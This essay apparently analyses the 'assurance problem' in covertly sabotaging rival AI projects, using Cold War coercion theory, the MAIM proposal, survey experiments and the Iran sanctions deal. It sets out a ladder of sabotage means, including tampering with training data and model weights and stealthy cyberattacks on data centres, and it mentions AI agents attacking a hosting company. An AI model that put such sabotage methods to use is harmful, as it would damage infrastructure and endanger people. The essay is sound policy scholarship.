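# The assurance problem in unacknowledged sabotage of AI projects

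## What does coercion need besides a believable threat?

A state that coerces another must convince it that punishment will follow if it refuses, and that punishment will not follow, or will stop, if it complies. Scholars call the promise of restraint a coercive assurance, and the difficulty of making it believable is the assurance problem. The problem exists even when the coercer punishes openly, with sanctions or air strikes. Unacknowledged sabotage makes it worse, because a government cannot easily promise to stop doing something it denies having done.

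In 2025 three authors proposed that states hold each other back from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects, covertly where possible. Whether such a threat can work depends partly on what the threatened state expects to happen after it stops. The ideas needed to think about this assurance problem come mostly from Cold War strategic thought.

### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A state using brute force takes what it wants or destroys what stands in its way, regardless of the opponent's wishes. Schelling remarked that this works against weeds and floods as well as armies. A state using coercion hurts the other side, or threatens to, so that it decides to do something it could still refuse to do. The victim therefore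 has to expect the pain, and the pain has to be "avoidable by accommodation". One example Schelling gives is the hold a policeman uses to bring in a prisoner. A stunning blow would disable the man, but somebody would then have to carry him. The hold hurts only while he resists, so he walks to jail.

The same damage can serve as brute force or as coercion. A state that wrecks a rival's computers so that they cannot run is using brute force and needs no promise. If it wrecks a few to make the rival switch off the rest, it is coercing, and the rival has to believe that switching them off will bring relief.

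Schelling also divided coercion by what the coercer wants. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make an opponent act. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) writes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that deterrence preserves the status quo, while compellence seeks to change it. A deterring state can lay its minefield and wait, but a compelling state has to make the first move and often has to keep up the punishment until the other side yields. It must also set a deadline and say how much it wants, since a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far.

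Schelling noted that a threat to make an opponent stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence. Threats against large AI developers will usually be of this kind, because these developers train one model after another and will usually be in the middle of that work when a threat arrives. Whoever makes the threat may call it deterrence, but the target still has to change course and will want to know what it gets for doing so.

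### The promise inside the threat

Schelling illustrates his central point about assurance with the threat "One more step and I shoot." It can stop a man only if he believes that the gunman won't shoot him if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep coming.

Deterrence usually implies a promise not to shoot if the opponent stays back, and each day that the opponent does so and nobody shoots confirms it a little more. A state that wants to compel its opponent to move back a mile has a harder promise to make, because it must also promise not to demand a second mile afterward. Schelling thought this difficult to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

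He added that, in practice, the coercer must be able to stop or reverse the punishment when the enemy complies, because otherwise the enemy has no inducement to do so. When compliance means staying stopped, as it would for a banned AI project, the coercer also needs some pledge or hostage, or else the ability to start punishing again. That ability gives the target a reason to keep complying, but it is also what the target has most reason to fear.

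Schelling sometimes threatened his children, vaguely, with his anger. The threat stopped working when one child pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already", because good behaviour could no longer prevent that anger.

A coercive assurance is a promise to leave a state alone if it complies. Pauly distinguishes it from general reassurance between adversaries, which amounts to "I mean you no harm". A coercer does mean harm if the target refuses, and has to convince the target both that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it. Steps that strengthen the threat can weaken the promise, a problem Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma". He also distinguishes assurances from inducements, which offer a benefit such as aid or investment.

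In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro reduce the target's decision to how likely the coercer is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. They cite political scientist Thomas Christensen's explanation of China's entry into the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable. He then dismissed American promises of restraint, which were the main reason for China to stay out.

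### The arithmetic of compliance

A small calculation makes the point exact. Suppose that the target values its project at V and that punishment would cost it C. It expects punishment with probability p if it defies and with probability q if it complies. Defiance keeps the project but risks the punishment, so its expected value is V − pC. Compliance gives up the project and still carries some risk, so its expected value is −qC. The target does better by complying only when

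**V < (p − q)C**

Let V be 40, C be 100 and p be 0.8. Defiance is worth 40 − 80, or −40, and compliance is worth −100q, so the target complies only if q is below 0.4. If the target sees a 50% chance of further punishment after complying, it expects to lose 50 by complying and 40 by defying. It therefore continues the project, even though it believes the threat and fears the punishment.

Both probabilities are the target's beliefs. A coercer who sincerely intends to stop may still fail because the target expects the sabotage to continue. A more believable threat doesn't always help either. If the coercer raises p from 0.8 to 0.9 by a step that also raises q from 0.3 to 0.6, the right-hand side falls from 50 to 30, and a target that would have complied now defies.

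A more severe punishment can make up for some distrust. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, a punishment of a little over 133 would secure compliance. But the required punishment grows without limit as q approaches p, and when the two are equal, no punishment gives the target a reason to comply.

The formula is crude because it treats the target as a single, calculating, risk-neutral actor and leaves out pride and reputation. It also assumes that punishment does the same harm after compliance as after defiance. If the harm after compliance is a different amount, C′, the condition becomes V < pC − qC′.

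The same comparison appears in a more elaborate model. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers. The defender receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack has happened and who launched it, and then decides whom to punish. Each possible attacker corresponds to the coerced target. He weighs his gain from attacking against the *increase* in his chance of punishment, because the defender might punish him even if he does nothing. If the harm from punishment is set at 1, he holds back when his gain is less than p − q, which is the same condition as before.

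In the model, q can also exceed zero because the defender reacts to a false alarm or blames the wrong party, without intending to break a promise. A state would make the same mistake if it sabotaged an ordinary commercial data centre that it took for a forbidden AI project. A target that knows how often foreign intelligence services misread what they see has to allow for such mistakes, even if it trusts the other government's motives.

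### Unnoticed, unattributed and denied

"Covert" can describe harm that nobody recognises as an attack, an attack whose perpetrator nobody knows, or an attack whose perpetrator everyone knows but who denies it. The target's position is very different in each case.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the Iranians at first suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage from within. European security researchers eventually found the worm after it had infected computers around the world. Damage that a target blames on faulty parts may slow its project but cannot coerce it, because the target sees no threat and so has no reason to look for a demand.

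In other cases the victim knows it was attacked but is wrong or unsure about who did it. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks while the country was preparing for possible military action over Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Some attackers cause such errors deliberately. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. AI can also make attackers harder to identify. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the AI hosting company published in July, reported an attack by AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. A victim in this position may guess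 what the attacker wants, but it does not know whose promise to seek.

A state may also deny responsibility when its role is known, as Russia at first did after soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in March 2014. Such cases involve attribution, which is the target's judgement of who caused the harm, without acknowledgement, which only the responsible state can give. Coercion can work here in principle, because the target can connect the harm with a demand and with a government able to stop it, but that government maintains that it has nothing to stop. From here on, "unacknowledged sabotage" mainly means sabotage where the target knows or strongly suspects which state is responsible and that state denies it.

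Sabotage that is unexplained at first can later be attributed to a state. Stuxnet began as unexplained breakdowns, and specialists now generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. A target may also be only partly sure who was responsible. If it is 70 per cent sure, it has to decide how far to trust a promise from the suspected state.

Schelling saw that deniable pressure can let a coercer back down without losing face. He imagined a driver who tries to make another car move by creeping forward and nudging its fenders. If the other car stays put, the driver can stop and limit his losses. He also avoids embarrassment if he has made the contact look accidental or can blame an impetuous chauffeur.

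### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply these questions to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might dominate every other state, and a state that built it and lost control of it might endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would accept neither prospect and would disable the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, though states would have to work to keep it stable.

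They arrange the means of disruption as a ladder:

- **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what a rival project is doing and where it is weak.
- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders tamper with training data, chip factories or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model disappoints.
- **Overt cyberattacks.** The attacker visibly disrupts cooling systems or nearby power plants.
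- **Physical attacks.** The attacker strikes data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- **Broader hostilities.** The attacker threatens or strikes assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, so deterrence depends largely on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

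For the threat to deter, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", meaning that each government must know that the other is ready and know that the other knows it. They also recommend cyberattacks that leave "few overt signs of intrusion" and cause little diplomatic trouble, with the natural unpredictability of AI training as cover. The two recommendations are compatible, because a state can announce that it is prepared to sabotage and still deny each particular act. But public readiness only raises p, the target's expectation of punishment if it defies. It doesn't lower q, the target's expectation of punishment even if it complies, and a target that knows its rival is both ready to sabotage and inclined to hide it may set q rather high.

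*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to offering an assurance when it discusses ordinary AI services. It says that inspections and other forms of transparency would let states tell a destabilising project from a data centre that merely serves consumers, which would reduce the risk of "blanket sabotage". This is a useful promise about what the saboteur will spare, but it leaves open what happens to a state that has closed a forbidden project.

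Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics who had compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. They say that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and that it "doesn't depend on attribution" because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. This is a good argument about p, since a developer who expects somebody to ruin a training run has less reason to begin it. The argument is weaker for q, because a target that has stopped and wants the attacks to end must know which government can end them.

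Hendrycks and Khoja discuss distrust of the builder's promises, which is a separate matter from the saboteur's restraint. They observe that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise studies restraint by the state that builds powerful AI, and other governments' fear that such a state would use it to undermine their survival.

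### Seven conditions and a missing one

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, tested the proposal against standard deterrence theory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the conditions that successful deterrence must meet, which in paraphrase are:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor that line.
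3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the rival's potential net gain.
7. The rival responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

MIRI found several problems with MAIM, including that dangerous AI research has no clear threshold outsiders can watch and that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. But none of the seven conditions concerns restraint after compliance, so none corresponds to q in the inequality. The first five bear on p, and the sixth compares the punishment with the prize.

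Because of this omission, a threat can meet all seven of MIRI's conditions and still fail. In the earlier example, the prize is 40 and the expected punishment for defiance is 80, so the sixth condition holds comfortably, and the other six could hold as well. The target will still defy if it thinks it has a one-half chance of being punished after complying.

MIRI's list is a checklist for deterrence, where the promise of restraint is usually implicit because a rival can infer from a clearly drawn line that it is safe if it doesn't cross. That is a weaker reason for leaving the promise out when the rival has already crossed the line and has to come back. MIRI does mention "credible assurances for benefits sharing" as a subject for future research, but a share in the benefits of AI would be an inducement in Pauly's sense. It would reward a state for holding back without settling whether the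 sabotage would stop.

MIRI's essay also reports a pattern from tabletop exercises in which participants play out an AI race between governments. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both programmes but did not bring about the halt that a coercer would want. MIRI cautions that the sample is small, and the exercises do not show what would have happened if one side had stopped.

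### The public record up to December 2026

In 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, intended to stop AI progress. By early December 2026 no state had yet admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project, and no public evidence had established that one had done so.

The warnings since then concern vulnerability to attack. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 report that called security at the leading AI laboratories "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", despite some improvement. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as increasingly lucrative targets for espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and open warfare. Neither proves that a state has carried out such sabotage.

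The lack of a proven case of sabotage is only weak evidence that none has happened. Engineers at Natanz watched their centrifuges fail for more than a year without identifying the cause. A developer whose model came out slightly worse than expected might have even less reason to suspect a foreign government.

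## What makes a promise of restraint believable when the punishment is open?

Most research on coercive assurances concerns threats that governments make openly. The coercer states its demand, takes responsibility for the punishment and can announce when it ends. Even then, targets often disbelieve the promise of restraint, and a saboteur who denies everything would find it harder to make that promise believable.

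### Strong states and failed threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. Targets complied in full in 87 cases (41.4%). Challengers with higher military spending than their targets succeeded in 36.2% of cases, while those with lower spending succeeded in 59.6%. Nuclear-armed states got full compliance from non-nuclear ones in only 6 of 33 cases.

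The United States has been less successful at coercion than the average state. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites three studies in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% and 31% of the time. The average success rate across the major studies of coercion in general is about 35%.

These counts are weak evidence about why threats fail, because governments choose when to make threats. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has good reason to expect a concession, and a strong state may ask for more. Sechser warns that his comparisons look at one factor at a time and cannot replace an analysis that accounts for several. He also counts only full compliance as success, whereas Pauly counts any nuclear concession, even a temporary one. Pauly finds that attempts to coerce states out of nuclear weapons programmes succeeded in 15 of 21 cases (71%). The counting rule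 probably explains some of the difference between this rate and the usual 35%, and Pauly does not offer his figure as evidence for his theory.

Sechser left out threats without an explicit demand, since a target might defy such a threat because it misunderstood. Most covert sabotage would therefore not appear in his figures. Pauly also points out that broken promises are rarer in the historical record than the fear of them, because a coercer whom nobody trusts seldom gets a concession and so has few chances to break a promise.

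Scholars disagree about why strength helps so little. One explanation, which Cebul and colleagues discuss, is that a very powerful state can carry out a threat so easily that making one reveals little about its determination, and so does little to raise p, the target's expectation of punishment if it defies. Sechser argues instead that a weak target that yields to a strong state invites further demands, so it may fight a war it expects to lose in order to gain a reputation for toughness and deter them. Cebul and colleagues think the target's reasoning is usually simpler. It expects more demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has.

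### An experiment on power and reputation

Cebul and colleagues argue that power strengthens a threat and weakens the promise that goes with it. A stronger state can more easily punish refusal, but it can also more easily act against the target after the target has yielded. They do not predict which effect will be larger in a given case. A reputation for restraint, which a state earns by leaving compliant targets alone, should make the promise more believable without weakening the threat. Past restraint suggests limited aims, and a state that expects to coerce others in future has a reason to protect its reputation. Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then signed a series of treaties to convince Europe that Germany was satisfied.

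They tested the argument in March 2018 with an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to a fictional US president in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would harass and possibly fight American patrols in nearby waters. The Chinese president added that he looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over.

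The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and that China had either kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it. They then rated on five-point scales how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if the United States refused its demand, and how likely it was to do so anyway if the United States conceded. The two answers correspond roughly to p and q. Respondents also chose a policy on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if that meant more than 100 American deaths.

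*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) gives the full results. The table shows how many scale points each fact raised or lowered the average answer, after adjusting for traits such as age, party and education. The lower two rows cover the nearly 300 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree, a rough stand-in for policymakers. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

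| Group and fact varied | Belief that China would punish refusal | Confidence that China would stop after a concession | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: Chinese superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Everyone: record of restraint | −0.07* | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| Older graduates: Chinese superiority | +0.39 | −0.31* | −0.15* |
| Older graduates: record of restraint | +0.05* | +0.44 | −0.38 |

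In the full sample, both facts changed beliefs in the predicted direction. The effect of power on belief in the promise is the least secure result. In the simplest comparison, it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers apply a strict correction for running several tests, but it meets the threshold when they adjust for respondents' traits.

The results also fit the inequality V < (p − q)C, in which compliance depends on the gap between p and q. Chinese superiority raised p by 0.45 points and q by 0.21, which widened the gap by 0.24, and willingness to resist fell by 0.20. A record of restraint widened the gap by 0.28, almost entirely by lowering q, and willingness to resist fell by 0.25. The match is only suggestive, because steps on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" are not probabilities.

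Strength therefore helped the coercer in this experiment, so the experiment cannot by itself explain why strong states so often fail. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent rated China's threat only "as likely as not", so greater power could still make it much more believable. A state whose threats everyone already believes might plausibly gain little from more power and lose much trust, but they did not test this.

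A survey is better at showing what people infer from a set of facts than at predicting what leaders do, because respondents risk nothing and read a tidy summary, while a government would have conflicting intelligence. This survey also suggested part of the answer to respondents. Those who read about a restrained China also read that Vietnam was grateful, and the others read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied. Everyone saw the same words of assurance from the Chinese president, so the survey can test what makes a promise believable but not whether offering one helps.

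The researchers reply that the general public is a hard test for their theory, because officials are more practised at thinking several moves ahead. The results for graduates over 40 fit this argument, since a record of restraint reduced their resistance about 50% more than it did in the full sample. But the group is so small that the difference could be due to chance, and it is an imperfect substitute for officials because most of these graduates have never advised a president.

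### When a threat is enough

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which threats are useful much more often than assurances. Two states in a dispute can usually find several settlements that both prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one. Assurances become necessary only when the states would otherwise fight, which happens in the model when they value compromise outcomes too little or when power is shifting between them.

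Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40, and they can bargain without much trust. If half of the prize is worth only 30 to either side, however, an even split is worse than war. Bargaining can also fail if yielding today would cut one state's chance of winning a later war to 20%. That state would then expect only 10 from fighting, and its rival could force it to accept a share worth no more than that. It may prefer to fight now unless it believes the rival's promise not to press its advantage.

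Both conditions could hold in a dispute over superintelligence, because a half-trained AI may be worth little and a state that stops while its rival continues will be weaker next year. If they do hold, the dispute is among the minority in which assurances are necessary under the model.

As Cebul and colleagues describe the model, assurances work because leaders suffer at home if they break a public promise. Cebul and colleagues doubt that this harm is usually great enough to matter. Pauly is more hopeful about words alone. He cites laboratory experiments in which people cooperated most after promises they would lose money by breaking, but still cooperated more after unenforceable promises than after none.

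The common objection to all this work is that restraint needs no promise. Punishing harms the punisher too, so a coercer that has got what it wanted has no reason to go on, and the target can work this out. Pauly replies that this holds only if the coercer has a single will and fixed aims, and wanted nothing beyond what it demanded. Some coercers are insincere, as Japan was when it went on negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. Others value the punishment as an example to third parties. In 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the release of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized.

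Stopping a punishment can also take more effort than continuing it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, discusses the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. To keep their promise, the hackers would have had to unlock the files, and they made little effort to do so. After a week only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others may have had backups or files not worth the money, but many doubted that paying would achieve anything. Economic sanctions also stay in force until somebody makes the effort to lift them.

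### Why punishment can follow compliance

Even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that has complied. Pauly identifies three ways this happens and proposes a remedy for each.

A coercer may attach several demands to one punishment. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders believed that a concession on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued. A new dispute can also disrupt a finished bargain. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue moved to Qatar, which was to oversee the money's release. Before Iran had spent any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Pauly advises coercers to give each demand its own punishment, so that a target gets some relief as soon as it meets one demand.

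The coercer may lose control of the allies and legislators it recruits to strengthen the threat, because some of them want more from the target than it does. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and allowed it to leave. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. Pauly recommends winning such spoilers over, compensating them or keeping them out of the bargaining. A coercer that planned to punish anyway would have little reason to make this effort, so the target can treat it as evidence of sincerity.

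A concession can also reveal guilt. A government that admits to one secret laboratory may persuade its enemies that it has others, as Iraq feared in the 1990s, and they may raise their demands or give up on bargaining. A state that let inspectors confirm the end of one AI training run would worry about what else they might find. Pauly suggests that the coercer disclose what it knows. In 2003 American and British officials showed Libya intelligence from inside the A. Q. Khan network, a black-market supplier of nuclear technology, so that Muammar Qaddafi could see how little a confession would add to what they already knew. Qaddafi gave up the nuclear programme, but in 2011 American and British air power helped to topple him.

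None of these remedies guarantees that the coercer will keep its promise, and Pauly describes compliance as a gamble. He distinguishes the fear that the coercer will never stop from the fear that it will stop and start again years later. A coercer that settles only the first fear may still reach a deal.

### The sanctions bargain with Iran

The talks over Iran's nuclear programme between 2012 and 2015 are a good test, because the United States used versions of all three remedies and many American participants later described what they had done. Sanctions were the openly acknowledged part of the pressure on Iran, which also suffered sabotage and the killing of nuclear scientists.

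From 2010 the United Nations, the United States and the European Union imposed much harsher sanctions. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iran's central bank off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Pauly reports that Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. Secret talks with the United States began in Oman in 2012 and led to an interim agreement in November 2013. Under the final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

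The negotiators first had to decide which sanctions counted as nuclear. Washington had been adding sanctions since 1979, over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear programme, and had given little thought to how it would remove them. Iran feared that the United States would lift a nuclear sanction and reimpose it under another name, so the agreement listed the people and companies that would get relief and treated relabelled sanctions as a violation. Iran's central bank was a hard case because the United States had officially penalised it for money laundering. American negotiators kept that designation but let the bank recover its foreign assets and rejoin SWIFT. Iran would not agree to the deal without a new United Nations resolution. Earlier resolutions had tied the nuclear and missile issues together, so the parties negotiated one that ended the nuclear measures and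 kept those on missiles.

Congress was the main threat to the American promise of sanctions relief. Most American sanctions were laws that only Congress could repeal, although the president could suspend many with renewable waivers. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The White House first tried to avoid any congressional review and then settled for shaping it. Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed both chambers in May 2015, the agreement would stand unless Congress voted against it by a deadline. The president could veto such a vote, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block the deal. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official who had helped design the sanctions, thought the law left the Iranians confident that President Obama could deliver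 relief.

The United States also chose not to insist on a confession. International inspectors had published a detailed account of Iran's past weapons research in 2011, and the agreement let Iran keep denying that research. The Iranian files that Israel stole in 2018 added detail but little new information, which supports Pauly's view that the coercers already knew what Iran was hiding. He has found no declassified record of American negotiators showing Iran their evidence, so this remedy is harder to confirm here than in Libya.

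Two other explanations for the deal are that Iran elected a more moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, and that the United States agreed to let Iran keep some uranium enrichment. Pauly accepts that both helped. But the secret talks had begun before the election, and Iran had long expected to keep some enrichment under any settlement. Pauly's account of the Iranian side still relies heavily on American officials, who had reason to think their assurances had worked. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was telling his negotiators as late as April 2015 not to trust American promises. He may have judged the deal worth the risk anyway, or the sanctions may have hurt Iran enough to make him accept it.

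Pauly acknowledges that an earlier episode counts against the theory. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iran cut back its weapons research although nobody had offered it assurances. A severe enough threat seems to have made up for the missing promise, though Iran's concessions were partial and it continued some of the work in secret.

The 2015 nuclear agreement brought Iran real but incomplete relief from sanctions. Iran's economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, largely because it could sell oil again. But many foreign companies stayed away because the United States had previously fined firms billions of dollars for dealing with Iran. The Obama administration tried to reassure them, but Khamenei still accused Washington of working to deny Iran the benefits of the agreement. Even though the sanctions were published, the two sides could disagree about whether the remaining economic harm was an after-effect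 of earlier sanctions or a sign that the United States had broken its promise.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed the nuclear sanctions, although his administration had earlier certified that Iran was complying. The administration attached twelve demands to the sanctions, covering missiles and Iran's regional policy as well as the nuclear programme. American negotiators had expected the European and other parties to restrain any government that broke the deal. Those parties objected, but the United States made its sanctions effective without their support by threatening to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran.

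The review law had protected the agreement from Congress in 2015, but it did not bind the next president, who could end the waivers under the same executive authority that had made the relief possible.

The renewed sanctions hurt Iran more than the old ones. Its oil exports had fallen to a low of just over a million barrels a day before the 2015 agreement, and in 2020 they fell below half a million. But this time Iran expanded its programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, far above the agreed limit of 3.67%. Pauly treats the contrast as a natural experiment on the value of assurance, though it is an imperfect one because the demands had grown along with the distrust, and some American officials openly hoped for regime change.

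When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no later American government would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The talks broke off that June.

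## What does denial take away from a promise to stop, and what does it make easier?

The 2015 nuclear agreement did not protect Iran from a later American president, but Iran could check whether the other parties kept many of their promises. It could read the lists of people and companies due for sanctions relief, count its oil exports and see at once when the United States broke the deal. A state that denies its sabotage cannot make a promise that is as easy to check. But it can stop without repealing a law or explaining itself to the public.

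### Five supports of an open promise

A government that punishes openly can support its promise to stop by naming what it will end, pointing to a public record of having stopped before, ending the punishment through a legal act, and showing its chain of command. It can also face consequences if it breaks the promise.

When a coercive act is acknowledged, both sides know what ending it would involve. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so Iran knew that relief would mean the EU buying it again. A saboteur that admits nothing cannot announce that the sabotage is over. It can say that it wishes the target no harm, but it could have said the same while the sabotage was going on. It may also keep spying after the sabotage stops. Spying and destructive hacking use similar tools, as Real Instituto Elcano's *Coercion and Cyberspace* points out, so a target that discovers an intruder after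 making a concession may conclude that a new campaign has begun.

Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, argue that denial weakens a promise to stop, because a state that will not admit an attack looks deceitful. In May 2022 they gave 854 US residents a fictional story about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. Everyone read that President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" and that intelligence agencies thought Russia the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident. Some then read that Russia claimed responsibility, and the others read that Russia denied it. Those who read the denial were less willing to give in to Russia's demand that NATO stop supplying weapons.

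This is the most direct evidence that denial makes coercion less effective, but it does not show that distrust of the promise was the reason. Pischedda and Cheon also suggest that a deniable attack appears to demand little of the attacker, which makes the attacker seem unwilling to do anything more demanding. That impression would lower p, the target's expectation of punishment if it defies, while distrust of the promise would raise q, its expectation of punishment if it complies. Either change would reduce compliance.

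Complete silence can also make a target doubt that the attacker wants its compliance. Attackers are least likely to claim an operation that works without any change in the target's behaviour, according to an article on cyberattacks in War on the Rocks. If nobody claims the damage to an AI project, even privately, its owners may conclude that the attacker only wants to wreck it and will continue whatever they do.

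In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, China's promise was more believable when China had publicly shown restraint by keeping an agreement with Vietnam. A state that had secretly sabotaged Vietnam and then stopped could not cite this as evidence of restraint without admitting the sabotage.

A state that denies sabotage could still acquire a bad reputation. Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, point out that people judge secret conduct by motive and opportunity as well as by direct evidence. After foiling a coup plot in 1950, Bulgaria's government blamed the American ambassador, Donald Heath, because Washington opposed communism and Heath knew many Bulgarian politicians. Historians have apparently found no evidence that the United States was involved. In Joseph and Malis's mathematical model, the audience gives a government the benefit of the doubt only if secret action would probably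 have come to light. People can therefore blame a very secretive state for sabotage it did not commit, and give it no credit when it stops.

Denial also makes a promise to stop easier to break. Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise if they know about neither the promise nor the operation. Foreign governments may not punish the leader either, because the victim has to persuade them that the sabotage happened and who did it. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, asked people about a terrorist attack that intelligence agencies and the media attributed to a fictional armed group as the probable culprit. People who read that the attack had hit their own country were considerably more likely to blame the group with confidence than those who read that it had hit another country, although both had the same evidence. Anger explained part of the difference.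 A victim may also have secret evidence that it cannot publish without exposing its sources, a problem known as the disclosure dilemma.

Some of the victim's citizens may believe the denial, and *Denying the Obvious* identifies this as an obstacle to winning public support for a response. Recent events in Europe suggest that the consequences for the saboteur are often minor. Greene (2026) writes in *Toward Credible Deterrence of Russia's Shadow War* that Russian-linked sabotage there is rarely claimed and "almost never met with decisive retaliation". If governments seldom retaliate for sabotage, they are unlikely to retaliate because it also broke a private promise.

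A legal act of termination lets the target see what has changed and, if the coercer reverses it, when. A president can also end sabotage with a written order, but if the order is secret, the target cannot read it and will not know if a second order cancels it.

Denial may weaken a promise to stop most by obscuring the chain of command, which is often the purpose of denial. Pauly advises coercers to show that they alone decide whether to impose or lift the punishment, but deniability may require a leader to show the opposite. Pischedda and colleagues cite the political scientist Michael Poznansky's distinction between hiding a state's role in an operation and hiding the role of its chief executive. A president who can plausibly claim not to have known about an operation will have trouble proving that he can call it off. A state that acts through a proxy, as Iran does through the Lebanese group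 Hezbollah, faces the same difficulty.

### How a leader can bind itself

The losses would matter less if leaders could make secret action too risky for themselves. Spaniel and Poznansky (2018), in *Credible Commitment in Covert Affairs*, use a mathematical model to show when a leader would want to do this. In the model, an executive, such as a president, decides whether to take a covert action that others would condemn. A watchdog, such as Congress, cannot see whether the executive has acted and must decide how hard to investigate. A whistleblower may also reveal the action. If it comes out, the executive suffers a "revelation cost", such as a scandal or a criminal penalty.

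Suppose, with invented numbers and investigation treated as a yes-or-no choice, that a secret operation is worth 10 to the president. A whistleblower will expose it 20% of the time, and an investigation raises the chance of exposure to 60%. Being investigated also reduces his payoff by 3, in lost time and political capital, even if he has done nothing.

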